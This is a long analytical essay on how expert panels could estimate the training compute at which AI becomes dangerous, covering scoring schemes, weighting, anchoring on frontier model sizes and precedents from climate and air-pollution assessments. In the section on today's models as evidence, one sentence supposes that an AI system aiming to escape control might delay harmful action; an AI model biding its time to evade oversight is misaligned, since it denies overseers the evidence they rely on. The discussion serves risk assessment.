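Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward effort on questions whose answers nobody will ever check. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

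Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who made ten forecasts, about four weeks ahead, of things such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases. One group knew the five most accurate would win $100 each. A second group could win the same prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew the winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups' medians were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. The people predicting superforecasters did slightly worse than those predicting the truth when all five quantiles were scored.

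Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and objects that this differed somewhat from the method Karger and colleagues propose. The participants were predicting the answer of superforecasters, whom they knew to be better than themselves, so that answer was an obvious stand-in for the truth, whereas two panels of AI experts would be predicting their equals. Lehmann also cites an experiment with a related scheme, peer prediction, in which players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. Players who received a flat fee were more honest.

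In reciprocal scoring, any answer that everyone expects everyone else to give can become the best one to submit. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that the problem goes away if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work properly and that all who do will reach the same answer. For danger-onset compute, the second condition clearly fails. Two teams could skip the work, both submit 10^26 FLOP because it is in California's law, and collect the full prize.

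Even conscientious experts have a reason to shade their answers. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about being right and about the prize. If t is the forecaster's own best estimate, m is what they expect the other team to say, and a and b are how much they care about truth and prize, the best forecast is

f = (at + bm)/(a + b).

Suppose an expert privately believes that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, expects the other team to say 10^28, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. In powers of ten, f is (26 + 3 × 28)/4 = 27.5, so the expert reports about 3 × 10^27. If several experts on both teams privately hold the lower view and each thinks they are alone, the published medians will not reflect that view.

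The same pressure discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues reply that in a team of 50, where each member has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. In a team of five, that chance is 59%. If the fact is an AI company's unpublished result, the other team may have no chance of finding it.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. Their rankings for 2020 agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of total deaths were too low. In August 2020 the combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Reciprocal scoring gave the forecasters no incentive to correct this error, though it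 may not have caused it. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the differences were small on average.

The XPT also used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, but it didn't produce agreement among the AI experts. Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts rose by 35%. That group had only nine experts, so one or two people could account for the rise.

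Reciprocal scoring is a reasonable way to pay people for careful work, but it would be a bad way to set weights because the highest scores would go to the experts with the most conventional views.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, people also predict each other's answers, but the method was designed to reward unconventional answers. Everyone gives an answer and estimates what share of the group will give each possible answer. As *Creating truth telling* (2016) describes it, people score well if their answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more frequent than the group predicted. They also score for predicting the shares accurately.

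Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than the group had predicted, so the rule picks it. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

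Suppose 20 experts are asked whether 10^26 FLOP would be enough to make a dangerous model. Six say yes, while the group predicted, on average, that 15% would.

| | Actual share | Predicted share | Score: ln(actual/predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 15% | 0.69 |
| No | 70% | 85% | −0.19 |

The rule picks "yes", although 70% of the experts said no. That could be right if the six had seen a worrying test result that the others didn't know about. If the group had predicted 40%, the rule would have picked "no".

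The method has several problems here. It works on categories, so the organisers would have to break a range of compute into yes-or-no questions. The original version also needs many respondents, as Lehmann points out, though later versions work with two or three. In a small panel, a single vote can change which answer counts as surprising. If the members of a panel of nine predict that 25% will say yes, the surprising answer is "yes" with three yes votes and "no" with two.

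The theory also assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, but experts on AI risk start from very different views of how the world changes. They also know from published surveys roughly how many of their colleagues disagree with them. If everyone predicts the split correctly, no answer is surprisingly popular, so the rule cannot pick one. Prelec and colleagues also accept that the rule may pick a wrong answer if the available evidence is misleading.

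There is little evidence on how well the truth serum itself works. Most experiments didn't explain the scoring and just told participants that honesty would earn them the most. Telling people this does make them more honest, but Lehmann points out that it may be untrue, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest too. Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on any of these schemes for policy.

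Asking experts to predict the panel's answers is still a useful diagnostic. If far more experts see danger below 10^26 FLOP than the panel predicted, some may have been keeping quiet, and the facilitator should find out what they know.

### Reporting a prediction about the panel

Predictions about a panel are easy to mistake for predictions about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake in 2025, in its first report on the LEAP survey. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the problem and distinguishes three questions:

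- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common description of it?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would call progress rapid. A footnote described this as a question about a probability, and the main text presented the result as the chance of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 23%.

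The answers would differ even if everyone reasoned perfectly. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress were rapid and a 20% chance if it weren't. The overall chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But it can't correct the answers of panellists who misread the question, which was three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it, and others probably did too.

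The institute's wording was sensible because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but the organisers can score forecasts of the panel's votes by counting them. titotal suggests also asking for each expert's own probability, even though nobody can score it. The organisers of a panel on danger-onset compute should ask for both, paying for the predictions about colleagues but using the experts' own beliefs for the estimate.

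### How far the weights move the answer

Suppose a panel of nine has two camps. The three experts in the near camp put danger-onset compute around 10^26 FLOP, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The six in the far camp put it around 10^30, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the near camp has a share w of the weight, the pooled chance that danger begins below a limit is

P = wP_near + (1 − w)P_far.

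The near camp gives a 50% chance that danger begins below 10^26, and the far camp gives 0.4%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the far camp to the near camp therefore adds about five points to the pooled chance.

| Near camp's weight | How it might come about | Chance that danger begins below 10^25 | Chance that danger begins below 10^26 | Limit with a 5% chance that danger begins below it |
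|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A cut-off removes the near camp | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| 10% | Seeds favour the far camp | 1.6% | 5% | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 33% | Equal weight for each expert | 5% | 17% | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 50% | Equal weight for each camp | 8% | 25% | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 90% | Seeds favour the near camp | 14% | 45% | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 100% | A cut-off removes the far camp | 16% | 50% | 2.3 × 10^24 |

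A government that will accept a 5% risk would set its limit somewhere between 2.3 × 10^24 and 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, a range of about 1,500-fold, depending on how it weights the same nine experts, whose beliefs stay fixed. The limit changes most when the near camp's weight is small. Cutting that weight from 90% to 10% raises the limit 33-fold, and cutting it from 10% to zero raises it another 40-fold. Between weights of 33% and 90%, the limit changes by less than a factor of four.

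The worst mistake in weighting here is therefore to remove a camp altogether, and Cooke's cut-off can do that because of one or two seed answers. Once the near camp has a substantial weight, the cautious limit depends mostly on that camp's low tail. The facilitator would do better to question those three experts closely about why danger couldn't begin at 10^24 than to argue over whether they deserve 40% or 60% of the weight.

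On present evidence, the most defensible way to combine experts' estimates of danger-onset compute is a linear pool with equal weights and no cut-off. Performance weights have done better on ordinary questions, but their advantage depends on experts' skill carrying over from the seed questions to the target question, and nobody has shown that it does when the target is a capability that doesn't exist yet. The organisers should still ask seed questions and use the results to warn experts whose ranges are too narrow before they give their final answers.

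They should then publish the result under every reasonable scheme: equal weights by expert, equal weights by camp, performance weights, and each camp alone. For this panel, the headline figure would be a 17% chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP. The figure would be 25% if the camps counted equally, and from 0.4% to 50% if only one camp counted. A government that would ban training above 10^26 FLOP if the chance were 17%, but not if it were 5%, would then know that its decision depends on how much it trusts the three experts in the near camp.

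## How the size of today's models pulls the answers

Weighting combines the beliefs experts already hold, and a number they have just seen may have shifted those beliefs. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. When a panel estimates how much training compute makes AI dangerous, the most likely anchor is the amount used to train today's largest models. AI experts know roughly what that amount is, and the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are close to it.

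### What anchoring is

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on anchoring in 1974. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes how participants watched a wheel of numbers stop at either 65 or 10. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 45% among those who saw 65 and 25% among those who saw 10.

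*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects. The average is 0.825 standard deviations, and it stays large after a correction for unpublished studies that found no effect. If experts' estimates of danger-onset compute had a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, an effect of that size would make the typical estimate 17 times as high after a high anchor as after a low one. The wheel is a weak kind of anchor, because effects were smaller or absent when the number was random, measured something else, or was merely in view. Frontier scale is a relevant number in the right unit, so it should have a larger effect than the wheel.

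Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought people adjust too little. According to *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, people start at the anchor, adjust until they reach a plausible value, and often stop too soon. An expert who finds anything from 10^27 to 10^31 FLOP plausible would stop near 10^27 if they started from a frontier model at 10^26, but near 10^31 if they started from 10^35.

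The other leading explanation is selective recall, which *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* calls selective accessibility. To check whether the anchor could be right, people imagine that it is and think of facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind more easily when people make their own estimates. An expert who has just considered 10^26 FLOP might remember recent models' most impressive results, while one who has considered 10^30 might remember what those models still get wrong.

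*Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reports that studies of the standard experiment, in which the researcher supplies the anchor, have found no evidence of adjustment. Adjustment may matter more when people choose their own starting point, as experts do if they think first of today's models. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes a third cause, that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. If so, an expert might balk at "ten thousand times larger than any existing model" but accept "four powers of ten", which is the same amount.

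Expertise reduces the effect of anchors, but probably not enough to protect these estimates. *50 Years of Anchoring*, the preprint of the meta-analysis, includes an experiment with 1,968 people in which anchors had less effect on those who knew more about the subject. But professionals are still susceptible. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, opens with a judge who has mixed evidence and a prosecutor's demand for 34 months in prison, and research on courts finds that such numbers influence sentences and damages. In *What have I just done?*, anchors shifted people's estimates of their own recent behaviour. AI experts may know a great deal about existing models, but they know less about danger-onset compute than people know about their own recent behaviour.

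### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out how to measure the effect. They first had a separate group estimate each quantity without an anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors for other people. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. The anchoring index is

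(median with the high anchor − median with the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the two medians were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

Suppose half of a large panel first says whether danger-onset compute is above or below 10^25 FLOP, and the other half does the same for 10^28. The first half's median estimate is 10^26.2 and the second half's is 10^27.7. Using the exponents, the index is (27.7 − 26.2)/(28 − 25), or 0.5. Using ordinary FLOP, it is 0.49, but the two results are close only by luck, because the low numbers are too small next to the high ones to have much effect in ordinary FLOP. If the first half's median had equaled its anchor of 10^25, the index would rise to 0.9 using the exponents but only to 0.50 using ordinary FLOP.

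The two medians are 32-fold apart. If each half's answers are normally distributed on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the first half's answers imply a 42% chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP, and the second half's imply a 4% chance. A government could easily ban training above 10^26 FLOP based on the first estimate and allow it based on the second, even though the two halves knew the same things.

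A simple model treats each answer as a weighted average of the anchor, a, and what the expert would have said without it, u:

answer = (1 − k)u + ka,

where k is the index. With k = 0.5, both halves' medians imply the same u, 27.4, so the panel would have said about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP without an anchor. The model assumes that both anchors pull equally hard. A third group with no anchor could check this. If its median were 27.0, the low anchor would have pulled the answers 40% of the way towards itself and the high anchor 70%. Several experiments have found that anchors above the truth do pull harder than anchors below it.

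Anchoring on frontier scale would also make experts look too certain. The table shows the same model applied to one expert's quantiles, with a frontier of 10^26 FLOP and an index of 0.5.

| Expert's quantile | Without the anchor | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 50% | 10^28 | 10^27 |
| 95% | 10^32 | 10^29 |

In this example, the median falls tenfold, so the expert sounds more worried, but a government that sets its limit at the 5% point would set it ten times too high. The example only illustrates why organisers should look at the low tail as well as the median, since nobody knows whether anchors pull every quantile equally.

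### What forecasters did with training costs

No published experiment appears to have measured the anchoring index for estimates of training compute. The nearest evidence comes from the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, where forecasters estimated how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares this with Ajeya Cotra's forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Cotra had written a report for Open Philanthropy in 2020 on when developers could afford enough compute to build AI that transforms the economy.

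By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run so far was already above $35 million, with more than a year left. The estimate was still less than a tenth of Cotra's forecast for two years later.

The forecasters' written reasons suggest why their median was low. Hadshar reports that those who gave low forecasts applied a "modest multiplier" to current costs. One argument was that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years; the median would be 3.5 times that amount. Those who gave higher forecasts started from bigger numbers, such as company budgets or the costs of past megaprojects, and assumed that spending would quickly grow towards them.

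The long-run forecasts also stayed close to the starting point. The medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest experiment would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That spending covers far more than one training run, so it doesn't refute the forecast, but it makes $300 million look very low for 2050.

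This looks like too little adjustment, but the evidence is only suggestive. Nobody randomly gave the forecasters different figures for current costs, so we can't know what they would have said with another starting point. They also had real arguments for low numbers. Large companies were cutting costs in 2022, and a shortage of data might have kept models small. After technology shares fell that year, Cotra also became less confident of a billion-dollar training run. Only about 31 superforecasters answered the question, and they weren't cautious about everything. They expected the compute needed for an image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years, whereas Cotra expected halving to take 2 to 3.5 years for transformative AI, which is harder to improve.

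Forecasts of the price of computing contain a clearer mistake. Some participants started from out-of-date prices and rightly adjusted them downward, but not far enough, so they unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did.

### The scale on the answer sheet

The answer format can also change people's estimates. The public's estimates of extinction risk were hundreds of thousands of times lower when people gave odds instead of percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute first surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimates were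 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more, but either way these answers mostly reflect the questionnaire. Percentages may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while the lightning example gives them a tiny probability to start from. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute discusses a related problem, that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once asked about them.

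The same amount of training compute can be stated as 10^26 FLOP, 1.2 million petaFLOP-days (a petaFLOP-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second) or a sum of money. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* cites a finding that "7,300 m" led to higher estimates than "7.3 km", so the choice of unit alone could change experts' answers. Ready-made answer ranges like Manifold's could also affect them.

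The full question proposed earlier for a panel also has this flaw, because it mentions 10^35 FLOP twice. An expert might take that as a hint that answers around 10^30 are normal. The organisers could test this by giving half of a large trial group a ceiling of 10^32 instead. If participants see little chance that the answer lies between the two ceilings, the change barely alters the question, so a large difference between the two groups' medians would have to come from seeing a different number.

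### When the anchor is wrong

On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run.

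In an earlier correction of this kind, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick reported this in a note he added to an article, and the blogger Simon Willison quotes the note.

One outside estimator has shown how such a figure gets revised. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explains an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had inferred the models' size partly from what Anthropic charges and what running them probably costs. The guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training data for each. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives

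6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26.

After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither assumption had to change much to cut the total by a factor of four, because the parameter count also determines the number of tokens, so compute grows with its square.

Suppose a panel had met in November with a dossier that gave 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a leading model that had actually taken 7.3 × 10^25. That figure is too high by a factor of about four, or 0.6 powers of ten. The effect on the panel's answer depends on how the experts reason. If the figure only anchors them, with an anchoring index of 0.5, their answers will be too high by half the error, 0.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about two. But some experts will reason that a dangerous model would need, say, a hundred times as much compute as today's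 best model, and their answers will be too high by the full factor of four. The table shows both cases for a panel with a median of 10^27.5 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten.

| | Median | Chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP | Limit with a 5% chance that danger begins below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mistaken dossier | 3.2 × 10^27 | 16% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Corrected, if half of the error had reached the answers | 1.6 × 10^27 | 21% | 5.4 × 10^24 |
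| Corrected, if all of it had | 7.9 × 10^26 | 27% | 2.7 × 10^24 |

The experts who multiply by a hundred have reasoned sensibly from a wrong figure. Training in how to resist anchors wouldn't have helped them, because their mistake wasn't psychological. Only the correct figure would have helped, which is another reason to have company staff supply it in confidence.

The mistake would also distort the panel's view of algorithmic efficiency. If a model reached its capability with a quarter of the compute people thought it used, its methods must have been four times as efficient as they thought. An expert who calculated a 36-fold gain over two years, or sixfold a year, should have calculated a 144-fold gain, or twelvefold a year. That expert's answer for 2028 methods would then need a bigger correction than the answer for 2026 methods.

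Anthropic's disclosure doesn't settle what the dossier should say. It covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may be exceptions, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26. According to backslashN, the figures include reinforcement learning. But they may leave out the compute used for artificial training data and for any larger model whose outputs the new one learned from, both of which the panel's question counts. If the organisers replaced 3 × 10^26 with "less than 10^26", the dossier's figure could therefore be too low instead of too high.

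### Today's models as evidence

Experts are partly right to let the size of today's models influence their answers. If developers have already trained models with 10^26 FLOP, and those models can't do the dangerous thing, that is the best evidence available that danger begins at a higher level of compute.

How much it should count depends on how likely a developer was to miss the capability even though the compute was sufficient. Let p be the expert's probability that danger-onset compute is below the model's training compute, and let r be the probability that the model would fail the test if so. After it fails, the probability should be

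pr / (pr + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 25%. If the developer was using the best methods and aiming for that capability, r might be 10%, and the failure cuts the probability to 3%. If the developer was building a cheap general-purpose assistant, r might be 90%, and the probability drops only to 23%. A failure by one developer with one recipe never quite rules out lower values, because another recipe might have worked. Failures by several developers are stronger evidence, but the developers all use similar methods, which makes the evidence weaker than it would otherwise be.

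The argument is strongest when evaluators can test for the capability directly, when they test hard with the safeguards off, and when the model is recent. The absence of real-world harm is much weaker evidence than a model's failure on such a test. Criminals may need months to plan an attack with a new model, and an AI system with the goal of escaping control might have reasons to wait. The developer's filters may also be preventing harm that people could do with a stolen copy. Problems have also occurred below 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish says that relying on that threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

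Better training methods weaken the evidence further. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2024 turned out to be safe. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, an equally capable model would take only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train with the methods of December 2026. The old model's safety is therefore evidence only about training runs below that size today.

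A smaller or weaker starting model can also overtake a better one through reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than o3 after pre-training but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. Anyone who had tested GPT-4.5 and taken its capabilities as the limit for models with weaker pre-training would have been wrong.

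If training runs keep growing at their historical rate of fourfold a year, a panel that always answered "a hundred times the largest model" would raise its estimate just as fast, even as better methods lowered the amount of compute that is actually dangerous. Some increase could be reasonable, since each new model that proves safe is some evidence that danger requires more compute. But experts who raise their estimates should be able to name the tests that persuaded them, and asking for those tests is a rough way to tell whether they are using the size of the largest models as evidence or just following it.

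### What organisers can do about it

Warning people about anchoring isn't enough to prevent it. *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* explained the effect to participants and asked them to resist it, but anchors still shifted the answers to 14 of 18 questions. Paying people for accuracy may not help either. The meta-analysis found smaller anchoring effects in studies that offered incentives, but the experiment with 1,968 people did not confirm this.

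**Extremes before the middle.** SHELF facilitators already ask for the lowest and highest plausible values first, so that the expert has a starting point on each side. This should help if anchoring comes from too little adjustment, but an expert can still estimate both limits by working outward from frontier scale, and then neither is an independent starting point. To counter selective recall, the expert should also write down why today's models might be nowhere near dangerous before giving the upper limit, and why a much smaller model might already be enough before giving the lower limit. Facilitators should also be careful with questions of the form "How likely is it that danger begins below 10^26?", which SHELF uses to settle on the group's distribution, because they closely resemble the comparison that creates anchoring in the laboratory. The values used in these questions should therefore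 be far apart.

Experts could describe what a dangerous model must be able to do, and how far today's best models are from doing it, before anyone mentions FLOP. This makes it harder to pick a round number near a legal threshold and justify it afterwards. In the two-stage design, the people who judge danger never need to see a compute figure. The second group still needs one and will still start from existing models, so this method reduces the pull of today's model sizes only in the first stage.

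A dossier that mentions only frontier scale gives experts only one starting point. Cotra's report offers others, including the computation a human brain does in a lifetime and the computation evolution did to produce it. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years. The figure for evolution is many powers of ten higher. These comparisons are speculative, and experts may settle somewhere between them, so the choice of reference points can bias the result. The organisers should include some well below frontier scale and some well above it, and explain the case for each.

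The organisers can randomly assign experts to briefings with different anchors and measure how much the answers move. The anchors should be true figures that the experts already know, because experts ought to change their answers in response to new information. Half of the experts could first compare danger-onset compute with GPT-4's rumoured 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other half with the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If the two groups' medians differ by 0.7 powers of ten, the anchoring index is 0.5, because the anchors are 1.4 powers of ten apart. Good reasoning could explain very little of that difference, since neither group has learned anything new.

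A panel of nine is far too small for this experiment. If experts' best estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, the index would have a standard error of about 0.7 with nine experts split into groups of five and four, even using averages, which vary less than medians. With 272 experts, as in the Delphi study of AI risks, the standard error would be about 0.13. It would make sense to run the experiment on a large group by email and not use deliberate anchors with the small panel.

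**Measuring the index within the panel.** Even a small panel can use practice questions to estimate how strongly anchors pull its answers. If nine experts each answered 16 questions, half with a low anchor and half with a high one, the panel would have 144 answers. Jacowitz and Kahneman's method can pool answers to different questions by converting each one into a percentile of the answers given by an unanchored group. The practice questions should be separate from the seed questions, since deliberate anchors would spoil a test of calibration. The result should be reported only for the panel as a whole, and no expert's answers should be given less weight because that expert seems easily anchored. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found no reliable way to measure one person's susceptibility.

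Using the index to undo the anchoring is unreliable, because a modest error in the index can change the result more than tenfold. Suppose an expert's 5% point is 10^25 FLOP and frontier scale is 10^26. The simple model puts the unanchored figure at 3.7 × 10^24 if the index is 0.3, 10^24 if it is 0.5, and 3 × 10^23 if it is 0.6. The correction would also remove any influence that frontier scale rightly had as evidence. The organisers should show the experts the corrected figures, ask whether they would defend them, and publish them beside the main estimate as a check on how much lower a cautious limit might have to be.

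## How experts have located unseen thresholds in other fields

No panel has tried to estimate danger-onset compute, so nobody knows how well one would do. The closest precedents come from fields where experts have estimated levels or extremes that nobody had observed. Three cases are especially similar: the warming at which parts of the climate system change drastically, the concentration below which air pollution stops killing people, and how far melting ice sheets could raise the sea.

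### Climate tipping points

A tipping point is a level at which a small further change has a disproportionate effect, such as the amount of warming beyond which the Greenland ice sheet will eventually melt away. *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reports what experts thought about five of them: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation and the El Niño weather pattern. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in a computer questionnaire. Nine declined to give any probabilities, which left 43.

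The researchers described three ranges of warming up to 2200, relative to 2000: less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C. For each range, the experts estimated the probability that the warming would start the change in each system or make it inevitable. The researchers didn't ask for the temperature at which a system would tip. The definitions were precise. Greenland had to end up "largely ice-free", for example, and the experts had to assume that people would cut down no more than 20% of the Amazon, so that they judged the effects of climate rather than Brazilian land policy.

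Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability. In betting terms, the lower one is the most the expert would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper one is the least the expert would sell such a ticket for. Someone who knows nothing can answer 0% to 100%. A third of the ranges were at least 50 percentage points wide, and the lower probability was zero in 71% of answers for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high.

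The researchers combined the answers by averaging the lower and upper probabilities separately, counting each expert only on the systems that expert knew best. They had no seed questions, so they also checked how much the weights mattered. With equal weights, the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes was at least 10% for low warming, 36% for medium and 69% for high. When they let each expert's weight vary between zero and twice the equal share and chose the weights that gave the lowest result, these minimums fell to 0%, 16% and 56%. Nearly all the upper bounds were about 100%, so they were not useful.

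Even the cautious figures were well above those economists were using. Kriegler and colleagues cite a damage assessment that gave a 1.2% chance of a catastrophic economic loss at 2.5 °C of warming and 6.8% at 6 °C, though a tipping point needn't cause a loss that large. A well-known 2008 review of tipping elements published the panel's ranking of the systems. Later researchers have also given probabilities instead of a single threshold. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* sets limits at several levels of likelihood and bases some of those limits on tipping points. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* runs a model with 11,000 combinations of thresholds and other uncertain quantities, and counts how often at least one of four systems tips.

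According to *Tipping points ahead?*, scientists first thought that tipping would take more than 5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, but recent reports conclude that 1 to 2 °C might be enough. That is about 0.4 to 1.4 °C above the temperature in 2000, which falls within the panel's lowest range. For that range, the panel's lower bound on the chance of tipping was between 0% and 10%, and its upper bound was at least 86%. Assessors have become more worried than the lower bounds suggested, but they haven't shown that the panel was wrong, because almost any finding would be consistent with bounds that wide. The newer thresholds are also partly judgements.

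### Fine particles in the air

Particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, known as PM2.5, get deep into the lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed to know how many deaths reducing PM2.5 would prevent, because prevented deaths made up 85 to 95% of the monetary benefits in its analyses of the Clean Air Act. It hired the consultancy Industrial Economics to interview experts, and *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) gives the results.

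Other scientists nominated the panel, which had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one specialist in medicine. Each interview took about eight hours. The main question was how much adult deaths in the United States would fall if the average concentration of PM2.5 fell by one microgram per cubic metre. The experts' median estimates ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%. Before giving numbers, each expert chose the shape of the relationship between concentration and deaths, and could include a threshold below which the particles cause no deaths.

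Only one of the twelve, Expert K, included a threshold. K gave a 50% chance that one existed. If it did, K put an 80% chance on its being at or below 5 micrograms and a 20% chance on its being between 5 and 10, which makes the overall probabilities 40% and 10%. Three other experts changed their estimates at lower concentrations, but only modestly. The complete question proposed earlier for danger-onset compute has the same two-part structure as K's answer.

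Only one of the twelve experts included a threshold, but that count doesn't show how likely the panel thought a threshold was. The other eleven thought that neither data nor theory supported one, but because including it was optional, they didn't have to give a probability. The panel's average probability of a threshold would be 4% if all eleven had said 0%, and 13% if they had all said 10%. A panel on compute should ask every expert for this probability, including those who think the answer is obvious.

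Industrial Economics did not try to get the experts to agree. At a workshop after the interviews, the experts saw everyone's answers without names and could change their own in private. Four did, though only one changed any numbers in the main distribution. The report names the twelve experts but labels their distributions by letter, and shows each one separately. In a test using a pooled distribution, no single expert changed the result by more than 8%.

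The EPA wanted the distributions because the margins of error in published studies reflect only part of the uncertainty. They leave out, for example, the possibility that particles don't cause the deaths, which two experts took seriously. Nearly all the experts gave wider ranges than the most influential studies did. The EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) also includes the panel's views, along with a statement from the American Heart Association and comments from the agency's scientific advisers.

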